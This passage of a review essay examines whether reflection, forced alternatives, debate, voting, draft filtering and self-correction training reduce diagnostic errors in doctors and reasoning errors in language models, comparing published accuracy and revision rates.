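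In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease and diagnosed cases six hours later. They scored 0.56 on cases that resembled that disease and 0.70 on cases that resembled one they hadn't read about. Mamede and colleagues report that structured reflection also counteracted this bias. Other groups have had less success. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* did not reproduce the original bias in residents, and *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes an experiment on dengue fever in which reflection didn't always correct the misdiagnoses.

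Trials that compare a quick group of doctors with a separate, careful group have also found no benefit. In an experiment by Ilgen and colleagues, doctors who summarised the case and listed alternatives before choosing a diagnosis did no better than those who gave their first impression. Mamede and colleagues think reflection works better after a doctor has committed to a diagnosis, because being asked to review it prompts a search for mistakes. They may be right, but the difference in results could also be statistical. A comparison between separate groups can easily miss a rise from 0.22 to 0.26 that would be fairly easy to detect if the same doctors answered twice.

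Reviews that pool the trials find a small to moderate benefit. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) put the effect of guided reflection at 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor using it would do better than about 65% of doctors who didn't. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 studies of a wider range of tools, with 2,732 participants. Without three studies that trained participants with the tool beforehand, it found an effect of 0.20, which would put the average user ahead of about 58% of non-users.

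The second figure is probably the better estimate of what a hospital could gain by introducing one of these tools, although nearly all the evidence comes from written cases. The analysis found no type of tool or participant with significantly larger gains, so it is still uncertain which remedies work best.

### Whether reflection helps only those who already know

Because their residents improved only slightly, the McMaster researchers argued that doctors who know enough to make a diagnosis usually get it right the first time, and that those who don't know enough can't find it by thinking longer. If they are right, most of the effort spent on reflection would be better spent on teaching medicine.

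*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which deliberate thought helped residents with complex cases but made students less accurate. Preparing doctors with the right knowledge also has a large effect. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, residents who hadn't practised comparing the relevant diseases were twice as likely to give the misleading diagnosis as those who had, and their accuracy was 40% lower.

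But the argument leaves out people who know the right diagnosis but overlook it. The second-year residents in Rotterdam learned no new medicine between their first and second answers but still corrected some of their errors. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, experienced doctors also improved their diagnoses of kidney problems by analysing their first ideas, although about a third of their final diagnoses were still wrong. The study was small and had no control group.

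Lambe's students often knew enough to name the right diagnosis but not enough to tell that it fitted better than its rivals. Reflection seems most likely to help people who can recognise the decisive finding when they see it again. People who have never learned which finding is decisive can fill in the whole form and still choose the wrong diagnosis.

### The cost of spoiling right diagnoses

Students in Lambe's study corrected 30 wrong diagnoses but replaced 40 right ones with wrong ones. The paper's percentages imply a correction rate of about 14% and a corruption rate of about 21%. These changes explain only part of the fall in accuracy. Some students may also have run out of time before writing a final diagnosis.

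Most trials of reflection report only average scores, which hide how often people change right answers to wrong ones. They also use difficult cases, where few first answers are right to begin with. If 22% of first diagnoses are right, roughly as in *Think Twice*, revision at Lambe's rates would raise accuracy by about six percentage points. The Dublin students started with 47% right, and at that level the same rates would lower accuracy slightly. So the two trials may disagree less about reflection than they appear to, although the rates probably change with the difficulty of the cases.

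Doctors are right much more often than this in ordinary practice, so the same rates would produce a larger loss. Making every doctor reconsider every diagnosis could therefore do harm even if doing so works well on a set of hard cases. It would also be slow. Full structured reflection took five to seven minutes per case in earlier trials, and the second looks in *Think Twice* took about two.

The evidence favours saving second looks for cases that are difficult or don't quite fit, and asking for two or three plausible alternatives instead of a long list. The doctor should be able to return to the original findings. Mamede and colleagues cite a checklist experiment in which participants improved only if they could do this, though rereading the case didn't make the McMaster residents more accurate. The evidence also favours comparing the diagnoses on the findings that distinguish them, since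 Lambe's students went wrong when choosing between diagnoses.

The prompt probably has to appear when the doctor is making the decision. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, residents in general practice studied examples of the procedure and explained it on video. One to three weeks later, they diagnosed new cases without being reminded of it. They were no more accurate than a control group and mentioned contradictory evidence no more often.

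## Remedies tested in language models

Developers can delete a model's draft, clean it up, or retrain the model to ignore it. They can also make the model think of other answers, as researchers have tried with doctors. Few studies report all three results needed to judge these remedies: the correction rate, the corruption rate, and a comparison with using the same amount of computing for independent attempts and a vote. Without that comparison, a method may look good simply because it uses more computing.

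### One question with and without forced alternatives

Suppose a model is asked when a patient will take the last of ten tablets if she takes one every eight hours, starting at 8 am on Monday. The tenth tablet comes nine intervals after the first, which is 72 hours later, at 8 am on Thursday. The model instead multiplies ten by eight, gets 80 hours and answers 4 pm on Thursday.

In a plain self-critique loop, the model confirms that 80 hours is three days and eight hours, so it keeps its answer. With forced alternatives, it must name and weigh two rival answers before it can keep its own. If one of them is 8 am on Thursday, the model has a reason to work out why the two answers differ. A smaller case would show which is right, because a patient with two tablets takes the second after eight hours, not sixteen.

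The second loop can fail too. The model might propose 3 pm and 5 pm on Thursday as rivals, which allow for a slip in the arithmetic but repeat the miscounted interval. It might also name the right answer and reject it, as Lambe's students often did. And if it had correctly answered 8 am at first, it would still have to propose a rival, and the tempting argument "ten tablets, eight hours each" could lead it to switch to 4 pm.

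Voting has a different weakness, in that it lowers accuracy when a model is usually wrong. If each fresh attempt has a 60% chance of giving the correct answer, 8 am, and otherwise gives 4 pm, the majority of five attempts will be right about 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time. Forced alternatives can therefore help most on questions that a model usually misreads.

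### Prompts to test the opposite

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of such prompts, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A player learns that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and proposes other triples to find the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tends to try 8, 10, 12. That triple fits both the guess and Wason's actual rule, any three increasing numbers, so trying it can't show which is right. Trying 1, 2, 3 would, because it fits only Wason's rule.

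Models played 80 games with various rules, and had 45 turns in each game to guess the rule and test a triple. With one added prompt, they had to make each new triple the opposite of the last in some respect. With another, they had to state two rules every turn, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The table averages the published success rates separately for six models that reasoned at length before each turn and five that didn't. Three Qwen3 models appear in both groups.

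| Models | No added prompt | Opposite triples | Two complementary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| With long reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Without long reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's main reported gain, from 42% to 56%, applies only to the reasoning models. For the other models, one prompt improved results slightly and the other made them somewhat worse.

Most of the reasoning models also wrote more per turn with the added prompts, so extra computing could explain part of the gain, though it can't easily explain all of it. Qwen3-14B went from 34% to 58% with the complementary rules while writing only 1% more per turn, and QwQ-32B went from 50% to 59% with the opposite triples while writing 17% less. These results are the best sign that looking for alternatives itself helps, apart from any effect of longer reasoning. However, Jhaveri and colleagues report no comparison with a vote.

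The scoring also counted a game as a success if any guess in the 45 turns was right, even if the model later abandoned it. This gives the same advantage as oracle stopping and hides any cases where the prompts led the model to drop a right answer. The model received an outside answer to each test, so the prompts may have worked by changing which evidence it collected. That would be useful for a model that orders medical tests, but it doesn't show much about how the prompts would affect a model rereading its own work. Neither prompt quite requires the model to propose a rival answer either, since one asks for an opposite test and the other for the complement of a rule the model already has.

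### Alternatives before the first answer

In principle, alternatives should be more useful before the model has written an answer, because there is no draft to influence them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, using requests that were ambiguous at first. In their example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting, then learns that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a launch failed. It adds the causes of the failure but keeps the tone of a board presentation.

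Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 54.2% of tasks when it had the full request and on 42.8% when the ambiguous version came first. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 62.3% to 45.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the results, which could have biased the scores, but the drop is consistent with the experiments that planted wrong drafts and with the MINT results, in which several models did better when the question came last.

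Lin and colleagues found that reasoning step by step before answering could make models less likely to commit openly to a wrong interpretation, but it didn't reliably raise their success rate. They also argue that listing several interpretations isn't enough, because a model can still build its answer on one that the user has ruled out. In a small test, a policy of resolving the ambiguity before answering eliminated premature commitment. But if a model resolves an ambiguity by asking the user, it receives new information, which a self-critique loop doesn't provide.

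None of these experiments compared giving a model the same alternatives before and after its first answer, so the advantage of early alternatives is still mostly theoretical. General warnings have done little at any stage. The prompt telling models that they might be wrong barely changed He's measure of entrenchment. In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, wording that imitated doctors' biases lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 10% to 26%, and three strategies for reducing bias recovered only a little of the loss.

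### Assigned dissenters

Some systems give the job of disagreeing to a separate agent. Microsoft's 2025 diagnostic orchestrator has a panel of five simulated doctors, one of whom challenges the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could rule it out. The main results compare the whole panel with human doctors and with models working alone, so they can't show how much the challenger contributes.

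*Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) describes a similar system in which an "Angel" agent defends diagnoses so that the system doesn't dismiss a serious condition too early. A "Devil" agent must rebut every diagnosis, whatever the evidence, to remove incidental findings. This might shorten a list that is too long, but rebuttals alone can't add a missing diagnosis. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried a conversation between agents on case reports in which bias was a risk, but they had only 16 cases and compared the results with those of humans.

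*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) isolates the effect of a dissenting agent in a system that predicts legal verdicts. The rate of false guilty verdicts was 23.2% when one agent acted as defence lawyer and 38.8% without a lawyer. When a generic critic with no particular side to argue replaced the lawyer, the rate was 56.4%, which was worse than having no lawyer.

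The lawyer didn't make the system reason better in general, since the system was slightly better at identifying guilty defendants without it. The paper describes the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the boundary between verdicts. When the researchers removed either the structure that tied the argument to the facts or the one that set out its logical steps, the system wrongly acquitted defendants more than 60% of the time. Adding the lawyer to another, specially trained model raised its rate of wrongful acquittals to 99.6%.

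A fixed dissenter is therefore a sensible remedy for a model that errs in a known direction, such as towards guilt. But a wrong diagnosis could be any of hundreds, so nobody knows in advance which answer the dissenter should argue for. An agent that always opposes the current answer will also oppose correct ones, and the defence lawyer's record suggests it may win too often.

### Debate compared with a vote

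Liang and colleagues proposed debate in 2023 as a remedy for Degeneration-of-Thought. Two copies of a model argued opposite sides and a judge decided between them. Most later studies test a version in which several copies answer separately, read one another's reasoning and then answer again.

Each copy answers before the debate begins, so researchers can take a vote at that point and see what the debate adds. *Debate or Vote* (2025) did this with five agents. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) had 23 small models debate in teams of three for three rounds, and compared each debate with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. They chose small models because the strongest ones already do so well on these tests that debate has little room to help. *MADIAVE* (2025) provides a counterexample. It had GPT-4o infer attributes that its input only implied,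 and gave each method ten calls to the model.

| Experiment | Single answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate or Vote* | 67.0% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| *MADIAVE* | 85.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% |

The averages in the first row come from *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies of multi-agent systems. In comparisons that also included a vote or a similar baseline, these systems beat a single answer 123 times, but 53 of those wins disappeared against that stronger baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the collection probably makes such systems look worse than a random sample would. But *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

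Even debate's win in *MADIAVE* took more computing, because the agents read one another's answers as well as writing their own. In Ferreira's experiment, debating agents wrote about as much text as the independent attempts produced, but they used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

Ferreira and colleagues found that debating agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of their initial wrong majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But a vote among independent answers from the same mix of models did about one point better than the mixed debates. Giving agents different personas didn't help. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three of the tests, and more varied ones recovered only part of the loss.

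Other experiments show that debate can turn right answers wrong. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debates among ten identical agents with agents that revised their own work alone. The debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and were no more accurate. In the worst configuration, other agents' reasoning led agents to abandon 70% of the answers they had gotten right. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate difficult exam questions, the copies agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Someone who trusted unanimous answers would therefore accept far more wrong ones after a debate.

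The case for debate is stronger when each agent knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five agents choose between four candidates. The evidence they all saw favoured the wrong candidate, while the evidence divided among them favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among 30 answers, which used about as many tokens. But picking at random would have scored 25%, and one copy of the model with all the evidence scored 92.5% with about a thirtieth of the tokens.

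The agents seldom shared everything they knew, and agreement then kept them from changing their choices. An agent whose four peers also named the wrong candidate abandoned that choice only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% when the researcher replaced the peers' messages with text from unrelated questions. This pattern is close to diagnostic momentum, and it appeared in agents that all began with the same misleading evidence.

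### Discarding the draft or cleaning it up

A clean restart removes the draft's influence completely, but a single restart is no more accurate on average than the first attempt. The developer still has to decide which answer to keep, or make more attempts and take a vote. Restarting also throws away whatever was sound in the draft.

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the sound parts of a draft. In one, the model rewrote the draft to fix its mistakes, then solved the problem with the rewritten version in its context. In the other, the model planned an approach without seeing the draft, used the plan to pick out the draft's correct and useful steps, and then solved the problem with only those steps in its context. The table shows accuracy with no draft, an unchanged wrong draft, a rewritten draft and a filtered draft, in that order. None of the final prompts told the model to review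 the draft, because that instruction is itself harmful in some models.

| Model | HMMT 2025 mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 / 53.0 / 68.8 / 59.2 | 58.2 / 38.2 / 46.9 / 54.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 / 42.3 / 62.2 / 45.8 | 47.0 / 26.7 / 33.3 / 43.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 / 67.6 / 74.4 / 92.0 | 66.8 / 39.4 / 48.2 / 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 / 40.8 / 48.8 / 43.2 | 57.6 / 22.7 / 27.0 / 58.4 |

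Filtering worked better than rewriting on the science questions, recovering most or all of the loss for these four models, perhaps because the draft hadn't influenced the plan. Rewriting left much of the loss, and the wrong draft may have also misled the model while it rewrote. On the mathematics, rewriting sometimes beat the clean restart, possibly because the drafts came from strong models.

Across six models and eight tasks, filtering beat the clean restart in 19 of 48 combinations and rewriting beat it in 12. In most cases, then, deleting the draft and starting over would have been at least as good, with at most half the computing. The researchers didn't compare either method with a vote. Filtering could also fail badly when the model had more to filter. With two wrong drafts instead of one, Qwen3-32B's score with filtering on the science questions fell from 58.4% to 31.7%.

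### Training a model to correct itself

In 2024, Aviral Kumar, Vincent Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself through reinforcement learning. A model rewarded only for its final answer can learn to give a better first answer and repeat it. SCoRe therefore began by training the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then added a bonus for improving on the first answer and a penalty for making it worse. Revision improved the trained models' answers, whereas it had made the original models' answers worse. With the same total number of samples, generating half as many first attempts, correcting each once and then voting gave better results than voting on uncorrected attempts. Few other remedies have been shown to do this.

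Cheng and colleagues wanted a model to start again after finding an error. They built 80,000 training examples for GPT-OSS-20B, half with wrong drafts and half with correct ones. Each example with a wrong draft paired a correct verdict with a solution the model had written without any draft. In the other examples, the model gave its verdict and reused the draft's answer.

| Problem set | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before → after | Right draft, before → after |
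|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% |

The large gain on AIME 2024 was an exception and is based on ten questions. Training consistently made the model do worse when it was given a correct draft. It then did about as well as the original model had done with no draft, so it seems to have learned to ignore drafts in general.

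Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many drafts are right. If half were, the overall score on AIME 2024 would barely change, from 45.3% to 45.6%, while the score on AIME 2025 would fall from 46.2% to 34.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right final answers, raised scores by 2 to 5 points when the model was given wrong drafts. Cheng and colleagues don't report how it affected the use of right drafts. Zhang and colleagues' training had the opposite fault, because it taught Llama 3.1 8B to keep its answers whether they were right or wrong.

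Jhaveri and colleagues tried training Qwen3 models to look for alternatives. They prompted the models to test opposites in the number game, then trained each model on its own moves so that it would make such moves without the prompt. They then gave the models competition mathematics problems, told them whenever an answer was wrong, and allowed up to five retries. The trained 8B model solved 18 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, compared with 10 for the original. It also did better on a second set of problems, but the 32B model improved too little to rule out chance.

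Encouragingly, practice with number triples could change how a model retries a mathematics problem. But the retries relied on oracle stopping, so the test can't show whether the trained model would abandon right answers if it had to decide for itself when to stop. The researchers also did not compare these retries with fresh attempts.

### Notes from parallel attempts

When one attempt goes wrong, a model can also draw on others that haven't. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, which also described how a flawed opening can trap a model, proposes a method called LeaP. The model makes many attempts in parallel and, at regular intervals, summarizes each in at most 256 tokens. A routing rule then adds a few of the other attempts' summaries to each attempt. Sharing the least similar summaries generally worked better than sharing the most similar, which fits the idea that an attempt benefits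 most from reasoning unlike its own.

LeaP cut the accuracy gap between flawed openings and fresh starts from 19.88 to 7.81 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. On all of AIME 2024, the same model's average accuracy per attempt rose from 64.5% to 77.3%, with little extra text. Each attempt with LeaP benefits from the work of others, so the fair comparison for the 77.3% is the accuracy of a vote among independent attempts.

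| Model | Vote among 32 separate attempts | Vote among 32 attempts with LeaP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | 66.7% | 67.8% |

Most of LeaP's improvement, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, disappears when the final answer is chosen by majority vote, because the attempts it corrected were mostly on questions that the majority already got right. Training the models to use the summaries helped more. The trained 7B model reached 65.6%, compared with 57.8% for a version with similar training but no exchange of summaries. That difference amounts to only three of 70 problems, two of them in a set of ten. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* gives good evidence that exchanging summaries helps an individual attempt recover from a bad start, but much weaker evidence that it beats a majority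 vote.

### Why harmful revisions are hard to block

Peer revision would be much safer if a system could accept good changes and block bad ones. Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that this is difficult because a revision does harm exactly when the original answer was right. A filter that could recognise harmful revisions would therefore also have to identify which first answers were right, and a model that could do that would hardly need the revision.

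Hu used a standard statistic, the AUROC, to measure how well signals such as a model's confidence distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six families of models. In one family, scores rose with model size but levelled off well below 1. A classifier that read the models' explanations for changing their answers scored 0.46, no better than chance.

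A filter based on confidence could catch about 95% of the harmful revisions, but only by also blocking most of the beneficial ones. It can still raise a score where harmful revisions outnumber beneficial ones, but mainly by stopping revision, which a developer could do with less computation by leaving out the loop. Hu also tried changing the models' internal activity to make them trust themselves more or less. This changed how often they revised, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together, much as suppressing a pattern in Qwen2.5-7B had stopped both repairs and damage to programs.

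When language model agents answered in groups, the outcome depended heavily on how many were right at the start. On one set of questions about common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right finished right 71% to 100% of the time, while groups that began mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time. Adding agents didn't help. The agents saw only how many peers had chosen each answer, so a correct minority might do better if it could also give its arguments.

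Disagreement among peers did help. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when every peer gave a wrong answer as when the peers' answers were mixed. Hu recommends adding information before a revision, for example from an outside checker or from peers that make different mistakes, rather than filtering revisions afterwards.

### When to stop or go back

The simplest way to protect right answers is to stop early. In Ferreira's debates, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first exchange and then stayed level through five rounds. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that more rounds of discussion before a vote lowered accuracy on a set of multi-step reasoning questions. A short limit sacrifices little in these cases, but it would have held back the models in earlier experiments that kept improving over many rounds.

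A system can also keep its old drafts and go back to one if a revision seems to make things worse. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, built such a loop for GPT-4. It scores every draft without access to the right answer:

error score = 0.4 × disagreement + 0.35 × doubt + 0.25 × broken step

Disagreement is the share of five fresh solutions whose answers differ from the most common one. Doubt is one minus the model's lowest stated confidence in any step. The last term is 1 if the model finds a step that doesn't follow from the one before, and 0 otherwise. The loop stops when the score changes by less than 0.05, when the answer returns to what it was two rounds earlier, or after three rounds. If a revision raises the score by more than 0.1, the loop restores the previous draft.

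The rule for restoring drafts raised the system's score from 77.1% to 79.8% on 440 reasoning tasks that Wu and colleagues built themselves. They also report that the rule reduced the rate of harmful revisions from 15.6% to 8.2%, but they judged harm by the same error score that triggers the rule, so the drop isn't evidence that fewer right answers became wrong.

A vote among five answers scored only 67.5%, but the comparison is unequal because the system generates five fresh solutions to score each draft and could generate 20 over three rounds. Some of its success may come from those solutions, which act as partial clean restarts and can reveal errors in the draft.

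The loop corrected 78.3% of arithmetic errors but only 54.2% of errors in a premise. The example of the patient with ten tablets shows why premise errors are harder to correct. Suppose all five fresh solutions also answer 4 pm, the model is at least 95% confident in every step, and each step follows from the last. The error score is then at most 0.35 × 0.05, or about 0.02, far below the 0.3 at which the system starts looking for an error to repair. Going back to an earlier draft wouldn't help, because every draft has her taking the last tablet at 4 pm.
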